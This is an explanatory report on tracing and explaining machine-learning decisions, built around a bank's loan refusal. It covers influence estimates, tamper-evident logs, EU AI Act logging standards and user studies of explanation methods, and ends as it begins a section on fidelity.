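The formula follows from a first-order approximation. Training on sⱼ changes the parameters by −η ∇ℓ(sⱼ), where η is a small step size. This changes the loss on sᵢ by approximately −η ∇ℓ(sᵢ) · ∇ℓ(sⱼ). If the dot product is positive, the step improved the model on sᵢ and sⱼ counts as a supporter, whereas a negative dot product means the step increased the loss on sᵢ.

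For example, a model might have two parameters and two checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the gradients are (0.4, −0.2) for the target and (0.5, 0.1) for the training sample, so their dot product is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. At the second, they are (0.1, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0.2), which gives −0.02 + 0.06 = 0.04. The influence is the sum, 0.22, so the sample mildly supported the prediction. TracInCP, the method that FG-Trac adapts, also multiplies each term by the step size η. Omitting η does not change the ranking of samples if η is constant.

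Chen and colleagues tried the score on a classifier of small photographs. One picture of a deer had strongly positive scores for other deer, from 8.85 to 12.14, and weakly negative ones, around −1.6, for frogs, cats and horses. One would expect this pattern, so it is some evidence that the score works. A stronger test would be to retrain the classifier without that picture and check whether its predictions changed as the scores implied.

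They also produced a report for one participant in a dataset on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It showed a positive influence on 22 other participants, a negative influence on 36 and a net score of 7486.968. The participant could probably do little with the net score. The report also gave the participant's role in training and the last training round that used the record, which a person could act on.

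The score requires gradients at the model's checkpoints. The loan model's trees consist of yes-or-no questions, so the bank cannot apply the formula directly. In 2023, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd published BoostIn, which adapts the same idea to boosted trees. The bank would need a method like it for its fourth log.

### Sealing the logs with a Merkle tree

FG-Trac protects its logs with a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of log entries into one hash. Take four entries from the day of the refusal. Real hashes are far too long to work with by hand, so here each entry gets a number below 97 as its fingerprint:

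- 09:02, scoring service loads model 7: fingerprint 12
- 09:14, version 14 of the code prepares her inputs: fingerprint 45
- 09:14, model gives a score of 540: fingerprint 31
- 09:40, officer confirms refusal: fingerprint 80

Joining two fingerprints a and b means computing 3a + 7b and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. Joining 12 and 45 gives 351, which leaves a remainder of 60. Joining 31 and 80 gives 653, which leaves 71. Joining 60 and 71 gives 677, which leaves 95, the root.

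```
            95
          /    \
        60      71
       /  \    /  \
     12   45  31   80
```

The bank publishes 95 somewhere it cannot later change it. Suppose an employee then changes the score in the third entry to 590, which changes the entry's fingerprint to 77. Joining 77 and 80 leaves 15, and joining 60 and 15 leaves 91. The new root, 91, doesn't match the published 95, so anyone who recomputes the root knows that someone altered the log.

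The tree also lets the bank prove one entry without showing the others. The bank gives the woman the third entry and the numbers 80 and 60. She computes the entry's fingerprint, 31, joins it with 80 to get 71, joins 60 with 71 to get 95, and compares the result with the published root. With a million entries, she would need only about twenty numbers. The toy rule is easy to cheat because many entries share each fingerprint. FG-Trac relies on a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

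FG-Trac writes the root to a blockchain, a public ledger in which each block contains the hash of the one before. Chen and colleagues recomputed the roots for all their runs, and every one matched. They could also retrieve a full history for each of the 60,000 photographs.

These checks can't detect an entry that was false when the operator recorded it. If the bank writes down "model 7" when model 6 produced the score, the false entry still gets a valid fingerprint. Chen and colleagues assume that FG-Trac's logging runs as designed, and they exclude operators who bypass or suppress it before the root goes on the ledger. FG-Trac also commits its roots at intervals, so an operator can still change recent entries before the next commit.

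Rerunning decisions closes part of this gap. If model 6 produced the 540, a rerun on model 7 will probably produce a different score, and the auditor will notice. A rerun does not catch an operator who invents inputs that fit the score, and the auditor cannot rerun a decision the bank never logged. Chen and colleagues suggest secure hardware that would attest to what a program did. A cheaper, partial measure would be for the bank to give each applicant, on the day of the decision, a receipt with the hash of the log entry. The applicant could then prove that an entry had gone missing.

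### What the records cost

FG-Trac increased the photograph classifier's time for one pass through the training data by less than 2%, and accuracy was 76.2% with the logs and 76.4% without. On two sets of brain scans, a more complicated model took about 2.5 and 2.9 times as long per pass with logging as without. The prediction step wrote no logs, so its time did not change. The experiments therefore don't show how much logging would slow predictions, the step that matters most to a lender.

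Keeping much more detailed records takes more resources. *PROVQML* (Akinwale and Lee, 2026) presents a database system that stores what every training record contributed to every update of the model's weights. In its motivating example, a bank manager suspects that recent approvals favoured one racial group. The final model gives race one of its smallest weights, but this neither confirms nor dispels the suspicion, so the analyst needs to see which past cases led to those weights.

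Training with these records took up to five times as long. In the worst case, training a spam filter with 57 input features took 272.80 seconds, against 54 seconds without provenance. The comparison is rough because the faster time comes from a different program, Radlog, and some of the difference may come from the two programs' designs. Akinwale and Lee ran both on one small machine because they could not configure Radlog on their cluster. Over 100 rounds of training, a table with 262,000 entries produces about 26 million rows of provenance. On a larger dataset of web pages, the system completed 100 rounds only when it used a quarter of the data.

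| System | What it records | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, photographs | Each sample's use and estimated influence | 9.31 s per pass rises to 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| Chen and colleagues, autism brain scans | The same, plus weight given to each kind of data | 0.53 s per pass rises to 1.31 s | 1.07 GB |
| Akinwale and Lee, spam filter | Each record's part in each update | 54 s rises to 272.80 s | About 26 million rows |
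| Belhajjame and colleagues, German credit | Origin of each row and value during preparation | Under 2 s added | 0.36 MB |

ProvQML handles linear models, logistic regression and support vector machines, all fairly simple. Support for neural networks remains future work, and boosted trees are not among the models tested. For the loan model, the methods that need little computation are enough to answer the woman's complaint about her employment. Those that need more help show which past borrowers influenced the model.

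### Used, influential or merely similar

When people say that an output "comes from" certain training data, they may mean that the developers used a record in training, that the record influenced the output, or that the output resembles the record. These claims require different evidence, and any one of them can be true while another is false.

A sealed training role log is good evidence that a record was used in training, but not that it influenced a particular output. A record influenced an output if the output would have been different without it. The direct test is to retrain the model without the record and compare the outputs. For the loan model, this would take up to 80,000 retrainings, so researchers estimate influence instead.

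A record can be in the training data and have almost no effect on the model. In Akinwale and Lee's bank example, the untrained model already classifies the first customer correctly. That customer contributes about −0.0000005 to the first update of the weight for age, while the contributions of all customers add up to 288. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the bank's use of this record that it shaped the model, at least for that update.

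Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence functions, an older method of estimating influence, often agree poorly with the results of actual retraining in neural networks. FG-Trac's Merkle tree can prove that a score in the fourth log is the one the system computed at the time, but the score is still only an estimate.

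Resemblance is the easiest of the three to establish. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu, Blanton and colleagues presented in 2025 for the open Olmo language models, does this within seconds across trillions of tokens of training data. It searches an index of the data for stretches of the model's answer that appear there word for word. It keeps the longest and most distinctive stretches, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation.

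Because the index covers the model's own training data, a match shows that a document's text resembles the output and that the developers had the document in their collection. It does not show that the document influenced the output, and Liu and colleagues caution against reading matches as causes. If a model writes a well-known sentence about the French Revolution, thousands of training documents may contain it, and removing any one of them would probably not change the output.

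Training documents also seem to influence outputs that they don't closely resemble. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages tended to share words with the output in the smaller models, but in the larger ones they more often shared a theme, sometimes across languages. A search for matching words would miss passages that share only a theme. These estimates are weaker evidence than retraining would give, but they are a good reason not to treat an empty search result as proof that a document played no part.

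The bank could make the same mistake. A loan officer might explain the woman's refusal by showing her five past borrowers with similar debts who defaulted. Their similarity is easy to check, but it doesn't show that those five loans lowered her score. If the bank granted them after it trained model 7, they cannot have done so.

### Audit trails for language models

When someone relies on a single answer from a language model, the training data may matter less than the input the model received for that answer. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish training data, which changes a model's parameters, from a user's query, which does not. Suppose the bank uses a language model to draft its refusal letters. The software retrieves passages from the bank's lending policy and passes them to the model along with the case, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If a letter cites a rule that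 the bank abolished last year, an auditor will want to know which passages the model received.

An audit trail records these steps as they happen. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) proposed one for language models, with a standard set of events over a model's life and a store that software can only add to. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) extends the idea to workflows that mix language models with ordinary data processing. It is a small software library with six types of event: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model's output, a decision, and a person's sign-off. Each event links to the earlier ones it depends on, so a reviewer can trace the letter back to the policy document, much as in the PROV graph.

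AuditWeave protects its trail with a chain of hashes, in which each event includes the hash of the one before. Nakrani altered 2,000 trails by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting events, and the check detected every alteration. Recording an event took about 22 millionths of a second, a tiny fraction of the time a language model takes to write a sentence. Nakrani acknowledges that the detection rate follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the program has no obvious bugs.

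Anyone who controls the chain's storage can change an event and recompute all the later hashes, so the false trail passes the check. FG-Trac avoids this weakness by publishing its root. Nakrani leaves outside publication of the latest hash to future work and, like Chen and colleagues, assumes honest recording. The library can store a confidential document's hash instead of its text, but erasing personal data from a log that only grows is harder.

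The links in such a trail record only that the software gave the model a passage before the model wrote the letter. The passage may not have influenced the letter, since the model could have ignored it and produced the rule from its training.

### Article 12 and the draft logging standards

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, the logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider to monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer to monitor its operation.

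The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for credit scoring, so the bank will have to decide which events serve the three purposes. The logging duty for its kind of system starts only in December 2027.

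Other articles cover some of what Article 12 leaves out. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while banks keep them as part of their records under financial services law. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe where the training data came from. The Act therefore covers both ends of the provenance graph, but in separate documents that Article 12 does not require anyone to link.

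Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, appears in *AI trustworthiness framework*, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) submitted for comment in May 2026. This part covers only logging, although an earlier plan described in AESIA's guide also included transparency and human oversight. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the automatic logs, enough about how the system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

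That is a narrower aim than reconstructing one refusal. A log could satisfy the definition by showing that model 7 ran throughout March and only on loan applications, without preserving the forty values behind the woman's score. The definition names the authority and the provider, so an applicant would benefit only indirectly.

The draft scales its demands to the possible harm. The provider must choose a level of traceability based on the hazards it has identified. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. The provider must also keep reassessing which events to log. An event can be an expected change that fails to occur, so in lending, a missed human review could count as an event to record.

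ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, covers the engineering of logs. A log entry can contain a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight can each trigger logging. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing which events to log and specify what happens if, for example, the log's memory fills up.

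Much of the draft is conditional. Systems must allow people to trace connections between events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Linking the woman's score to the officer's confirmation would be easy, so the bank could hardly claim that it was infeasible, but it might argue that the link is not necessary to manage any risk it has identified. A deeper difficulty, according to the draft's introduction, is that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

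In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation and the European one, prEN 18229-1, ties it to the AI Act. Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in early June 2026, but ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. On its project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute DIN already uses the designation "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still labels the European version a final draft. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 at the end of May 2027, about six months before the duty begins for credit scoring.

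On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The logging draft takes its general definition of traceability, the ability to trace an AI system and its history, from the draft of that standard. Until the logging standard gets the same status, following it is good practice but gives a bank no legal presumption of compliance with Article 12.

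### How much outsiders can trace today

The methods above work in experiments where the researchers control the whole pipeline. Published datasets and models are much harder to trace. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and where a site did state one, it was wrong more than half the time. A licence is among the simplest facts to pass along with a dataset, so if it is lost this often, there is little reason to expect records of the cleaning steps to survive.

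Such errors spread because people build datasets out of other datasets. A developer who copies a wrong licence from a hosting site may still have a formally complete record of provenance. Finding the mistake requires going back to the original source, as Longpre and colleagues did.

Model documentation is patchy as well. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. This result is slightly better for traceability than for the rest of transparency. But a completed training section can be one sentence that names a dataset, with no version, code or seed, and few cards would let anyone rebuild the model.

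Companies with the most widely used models have recently become less open about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics such as data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to revised indicators and the addition of companies to the index. Training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Changes to the index are less likely to explain this gap within a single year, which suggests that companies largely choose how much to disclose.

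These audits measure what companies publish, which can differ greatly from what they keep. A developer that scores 14 may have excellent internal records that it could show to a regulator. The loan model would score close to zero on any public index because the bank publishes nothing about it, yet the bank's auditor can trace the woman's refusal to a blank box on a form. By contrast, a regulator could order the release of the missing history of the Kaggle stroke and diabetes data only if someone had written it down.

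## Explainability: whether people understand the model

The auditor traced the woman's refusal to a blank box on a form without knowing how the model's 600 trees work. But a loan officer deciding when to overrule the model needs some idea of how it behaves, as does an applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying. Researchers disagree about what such people should understand, and each definition of explainability implies a different test.

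### What it means to understand a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton distinguished three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, training provably settles on a single solution. Lipton noted that deep learning offered no such guarantee.

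The bank's short tree is simulatable, since anyone can follow two questions to an answer. The loan model is not simulatable and is only partly decomposable. People can read each question in its 600 trees, but the number one tree adds to the score means nothing by itself.

Later papers define these terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested levels, so a simulatable model is always also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the procedure that turns an input into an output, whereas Lipton applied it to training. A bank that calls its model algorithmically transparent could therefore be describing either one.

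*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. This excludes justification, which shows that a decision was good without showing how it was reached. For example, "People with high debts often default" might justify refusing the woman even if her debts barely affected her score.

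Miller's review of philosophy and psychology also found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, and often don't state the alternative. The woman might wonder why the bank refused her outright instead of offering a smaller loan, why it accepted her sister, or why it lent her money three years ago and won't now. These questions need different answers. If her sister has the same debts but six years of employment on file, "your debts are 45% of your income" doesn't explain why the bank treated them differently.

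*Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) lists both understanding the cause of a decision and predicting a model's output as definitions of interpretability, but a person can predict the output without understanding the cause. An officer might notice that the model refuses most applicants from one town and predict its decisions quite well, even if the model's inputs don't include the town and it refuses those applicants because of their low incomes.

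An applicant may care more about getting a different result than about either of these. Lipton suggests that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it makes claims that could be proved false, and if there is some way to change the decision when they are. For example, the woman could use a payslip to disprove "You have worked for your employer for 0 years", but "Your overall profile carries elevated risk" contains no specific claim she could check.

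If the facts are right, she needs to know what to change. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would produce a different decision, for example "with debts of 38% of your income, we would have accepted you". According to Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, people expect the change to reverse the decision, alter few inputs, and be something they can do, which excludes lowering their age. These aims can conflict, and Stefanowski notes that even very similar methods can recommend different changes.

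| Definition | What the person must be able to do | A test with the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Work out or predict the output | Officers predict decisions on new applicants |
| Decomposability | Say what each part means | Officers explain every question and value in the tree |
| Algorithmic transparency | Know how training will behave | Analysts say whether retraining will settle on one solution |
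| Understanding the cause | Say why this outcome and not another | Officers name the fact that separates two applicants, and analysts rerun the model to check |
| Contesting or changing the outcome | Find a false fact or a change that works | Applicants correct or change a fact, and the bank scores them again |

All of these tests have right and wrong answers. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that used simple questions of this kind. To test simulatability, people chose the output of a formula from several options. To test decomposability, they answered questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves within a range.

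### Who has to understand, and for what purpose

Nobody needs to pass every test in the table. The bank's analysts have to find faults, so they need to know how the parts of the model interact. A loan officer has a few minutes per case and has to notice when the score is wrong. The applicant needs to know the facts that decided her case. A regulator may want to know why the bank refused one person, or whether the model treats a group unfairly.

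In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that the best explanation for a task might depend on factors such as whether the user asks about one decision or a general pattern, how much time the user has, and what the user already knows. They expect that experts will sometimes prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. For example, an experienced loan officer might distrust a two-question decision tree because it leaves out employment.

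Some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of sorting mail by postal code, a well-studied problem in which people trust the results. They argue that people need explanations when nobody can write down everything the system should achieve. The bank can measure how well its scores predict repayment, but it cannot fully specify what makes a refusal fair, so people have to examine the reasons.

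Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are poor judges of which explanations are useful to lay people. For example, analysts who have worked with the forty inputs for months may no longer notice that "revolving utilisation" means nothing to most borrowers. Yang and colleagues hold that one should compare how well people understand explanations only within the same group of users and the same task.

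### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of testing explanations into three levels, and researchers still use their scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. The bank would give its officers past applications, some with the short tree and some without, and count how many of the model's mistakes they caught in each case. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a person helps someone else do the same task. If a paragraph from an experienced colleague helps officers more than the tree does, the tree needs improvement. These tests give the strongest evidence, but they take a lot of the experts' time.

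Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task. In forward simulation, they get an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. They might also choose the better of two explanations. The bank could recruit several hundred people online for any of these tasks at modest cost.

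Choosing a favourite explanation is the weakest of these tasks, as a survey that Stefanowski describes illustrates. In it, 148 people looked at photographs of animals on which three methods had highlighted the regions that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. For each photograph, they chose up to two explanations as the best. ProtoPNet scored highest, with 1,045 points against 763 and 643 for the other methods. But people's choices often matched the features they had said they expected, such as a tiger's stripes or an elephant's trunk. They may have preferred explanations that highlighted those features, whether or not the classifier had used them.

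Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a formal property of the model, such as the number of rules it contains or features it uses, as a proxy for understanding. Proxies take little effort to measure, and a computer can search for the model that scores best on them. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments on people have shown that the property matters. They also accept proxies for immature methods, or where testing people would be unethical. According to Stefanowski, this kind of evaluation now dominates the research literature.

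### Whether a smaller model is easier to understand

The most popular proxies rest on the premise that people understand a smaller model better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, limits the depth of its decision trees in order to "ensure" that they are simulatable. Two invented trees show where this can go wrong. The first has three rules:

```
Is V17 above 0.43?
├─ yes: refuse
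└─ no: is V05 below −1.20?
   ├─ yes: refuse
   └─ no: is V31 above 2.60?
      ├─ yes: refuse
      └─ no: accept
```

Names like V17 appear when a data supplier hides what its columns mean, or when analysts combine forty variables into a few artificial ones. An officer who has the three values can predict the tree's output every time, so the tree passes a simulation test. But the officer still cannot say why an applicant was refused, and the applicant cannot dispute or improve her V17. The tree is simulatable in Lipton's sense but not decomposable, which is a problem for the claim that the levels are nested. A defender of that claim could reply that following the rules is not the same as reasoning about the model as a whole, but then the length of the rules no longer determines whether a model is simulatable.

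In the other tree, every applicant's path has eleven questions, all in plain words, such as "Has the applicant worked for the same employer for at least a year?" Each answer leads to a different next question, so the whole tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 questions and 2,048 endings. Nobody could keep the whole tree in mind, but the woman would have to read only the eleven questions on her path, and at one of them she would see that the bank had recorded her length of employment incorrectly.

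Lipton anticipated this case, noting that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path through it, so simulatability may need two measures. Path length matters to the applicant, while a regulator checking how the tree treats part-time workers may have to look at hundreds of endings and will care about the tree's total size. A count of rules ranks the V17 tree far above the readable one, but the readable one is clearly better for the applicant.

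In controlled experiments with lay people, Lage and colleagues found that both the size of a rule set and the number of separate concepts in it affected how well people could simulate it. Size is a reasonable proxy for comparing how well people understand two trees only when both are built from the same readable inputs.

### Experiments with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the premise on 3,800 people in four experiments. They pre-registered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not pick a convenient one afterwards.

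In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Four groups had help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the four groups came from how the model was presented and not from the quality of its advice.

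After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The gap between their guess and the model's prediction is the simulation error.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model had by far the lowest simulation error, as the researchers had expected. More surprisingly, a later analysis of the same data found that people who saw all eight weights, and so could have worked out the model's predictions with a calculator, simulated it worse than the other groups did, including those who saw no weights. The average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, for apartments with an average price of $1.2 million.

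People who were better at simulating the model did not estimate prices better. On ordinary apartments, people with the simple, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. The four groups' own price estimates had average errors that differed by at most about $16,000, and all four groups would have done better by copying the model.

The model overpriced the last two apartments, which had odd layouts, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1.5 million, and people who saw the two-feature model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average. People who could not see the weights gave estimates significantly further from the model's price. The other apartment was real, so people's estimates could be compared with its true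 price. People who saw the weights were less accurate than people who did not, and people without any model were the most accurate.

A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave much the same results. In the third, people priced all twelve apartments themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the strange layout, and that guessing the model's high price had pulled their own estimates upwards. They tested this on 800 more people by removing the guessing step and showing half of them a warning that the apartment was unusual. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model, but only among those who saw no warning.

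The harm is therefore real but seems fairly easy to prevent. The bank could ask its officers to judge an application before they see the score, or it could flag unusual entries. A note reading "employment field blank" would probably have helped the woman more than any view of the model's workings. The participants in the experiments were lay people working with linear models, and experienced officers might behave differently. Still, the group that predicted the model best was also among the worst at noticing when it was badly wrong, which is good evidence that a simulation test cannot replace a test on the real task.

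### Tests of explanation methods

The apartment models were simple enough to show in full. With a black box, people see only a post-hoc explanation, so the test has to measure how much the explanation adds to their understanding. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed and ran a careful version of this test with 32 students who had taken computer science or statistics courses.

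In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted its output on an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. Any improvement should come from the explanations, though seeing the same material twice might also help a little.

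The researchers never tested people on the examples that had been explained, because many explanations reveal the model's answer. They also balanced the test cases so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Suppose the loan model is right about 85% of applicants. An officer who could judge perfectly who will repay would match 85% of its decisions without knowing anything about the model. On a balanced set, the same officer would match only 50%.

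*Evaluating Explainable AI* tested five kinds of explanation on two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, a task similar to scoring loans. LIME lists the features that mattered most near one case, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output when it holds. A decision-boundary explanation changes the case step by step until the output flips. A prototype explanation shows a similar known case, and the composite combines all four.

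| Explanation | Change in accuracy on tables, in points (95% margin) | Change on film reviews, in points | Students' rating on tables (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 (±8.8) | +1.0 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +5.0 (±8.6) | +1.7 | 5.0 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 (±10.1) | −1.9 | 4.6 |
| Prototype | +1.7 (±10.1) | +3.7 | 4.2 |
| Composite | +0.3 (±10.3) | +3.8 | 5.1 |

Students had predicted about 71% of the outputs on tables and 63% on reviews before seeing any explanation. LIME on tables was the only combination with a clear improvement. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same 2,166 answers by type of test instead, prototypes clearly helped in the counterfactual test, by 9.5 points. Two of the twenty comparisons were therefore significant, and about one would be expected to look significant by chance. The margins of error are also wide, so some of the other methods may help more than the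 experiment could detect.

People's ratings of an explanation may not show whether it helps them understand the model. Students gave the composite method one of the highest ratings for showing why the system made its decision, but it barely changed how accurately they predicted the model's output on tabular data. Across the counterfactual tests, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more likely to predict the model correctly when they rated an explanation higher.

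In one of their failures, the model had rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet". The students had to predict whether the rating would change if "teary" replaced that word. They could learn from the explanation that "bittersweet" had been enough for a positive rating, but not what would happen without it. A bank makes the same mistake if it tells a loan applicant only that her missed payment was enough for a refusal. She may conclude that she would have got the loan without it, even though her short employment history would also have been enough for a refusal.

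### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have tested written explanations, which language models can now produce for any chart or score. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added such texts to seven common types of explanatory chart. People's sense of understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. It improved for every type of chart, and more for people who had seen fewer such charts before. Given Hase and Bansal's findings, it would be risky to assume that people could also predict the models better.

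*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) tested users' understanding of a model with questions that had right answers. One group could question an assistant built on a language model, while the other read a fixed list of questions and answers. The first group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and the second 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would have produced 20%, so both groups had learned something. The small sample could have missed a modest benefit from the assistant, though according to the paper, a much larger sample would probably not change the result.

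*Transferable XAI* (2026) reports a clearer success, because people who received explanations estimated the system's output more accurately than people who received none. However, they were estimating the output of the "AI explainer". The difference between predicting the explainer and predicting the model would matter a great deal with a surrogate like the bank's short tree. If officers learned to predict the badly fitted tree correctly 90% of the time, and the tree agreed with the loan model on 67% of applicants, they would predict the loan model correctly only about 64% of the time (0.90 × 0.67 + 0.10 × 0.33), assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated.

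User studies of explanations have often given inconsistent results on understanding, trust and performance, according to a survey cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). In one experiment that paper describes, explanations improved people's decisions no more than showing how confident the model was. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that most research on wrong explanations has measured trust, or the joint accuracy of person and machine, instead of understanding. Those studies do show that clearly false explanations can do harm. In a task on architectural styles, incorrect explanations left people worse at the task even after the machine's help had ended. But earlier work had not established whether people understand a model better when its explanations score higher on formal measures of correctness, so a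 high score is not yet evidence of understanding.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested human testing. Three people read each of these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their method on people.

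The true share is almost certainly higher. The search included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", which is probably the most common name for such a test. It would also miss any paper that mentioned its participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and note that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users and one in three offered only anecdotes. One in five is the more believable figure for good conferences, but it still means that most methods were not tested on users.

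Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were poor. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many used students to test tools meant for doctors or pilots. Some only asked participants to say yes or no to whether the explanation was explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained obvious mistakes. Some of the papers without human tests argued that their model was explainable by design and so needed none, but the people who were worst at simulating the eight-feature apartment model were looking at a model of that kind.

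### Language models as test subjects

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to give simulation tests to language models instead. The language model reads an explanation and predicts what the explained system will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this as a way to overcome the limited scale of human studies, but warns in its subtitle that such simulators "can bypass explanations".

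In the loan example, a language model could use general information about credit to predict many of the bank's decisions from the application alone, so a high score would not show that the tree had helped. Following Hase and Bansal, the bank should run the simulator with and without the tree, on cases where the loan model is wrong as often as it is right, and count only the improvement in the simulator's score with the tree.

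With these controls, a simulator can compare fifty versions of a refusal letter overnight and discard those that lack the information needed to predict the decision. If a capable reader with unlimited patience cannot work out from a letter what would change the outcome, most applicants won't be able to either. Simulators may also replace people when the explanations are meant for a program, as when one system checks the explanations of another.

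A simulator's success is much weaker evidence about people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the same test, before and after the explanations, on human users and on language models. Researchers can then check whether the two agree before relying on the language models, which are cheaper. Agreement on one task with one group of readers would not establish agreement for other tasks or readers, since a simulator that predicts how students read a chart may be wrong about how a worried applicant reads a letter.

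People also fail for reasons that mostly don't apply to a language model. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples when they had to make predictions. In the apartment experiments, eight visible weights seem to have overwhelmed people. A language model could easily multiply and add the eight numbers, so it would probably judge the fully visible model one of the easiest to predict, although people found it the hardest.

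## Fidelity: how closely a surrogate matches the model's predictions

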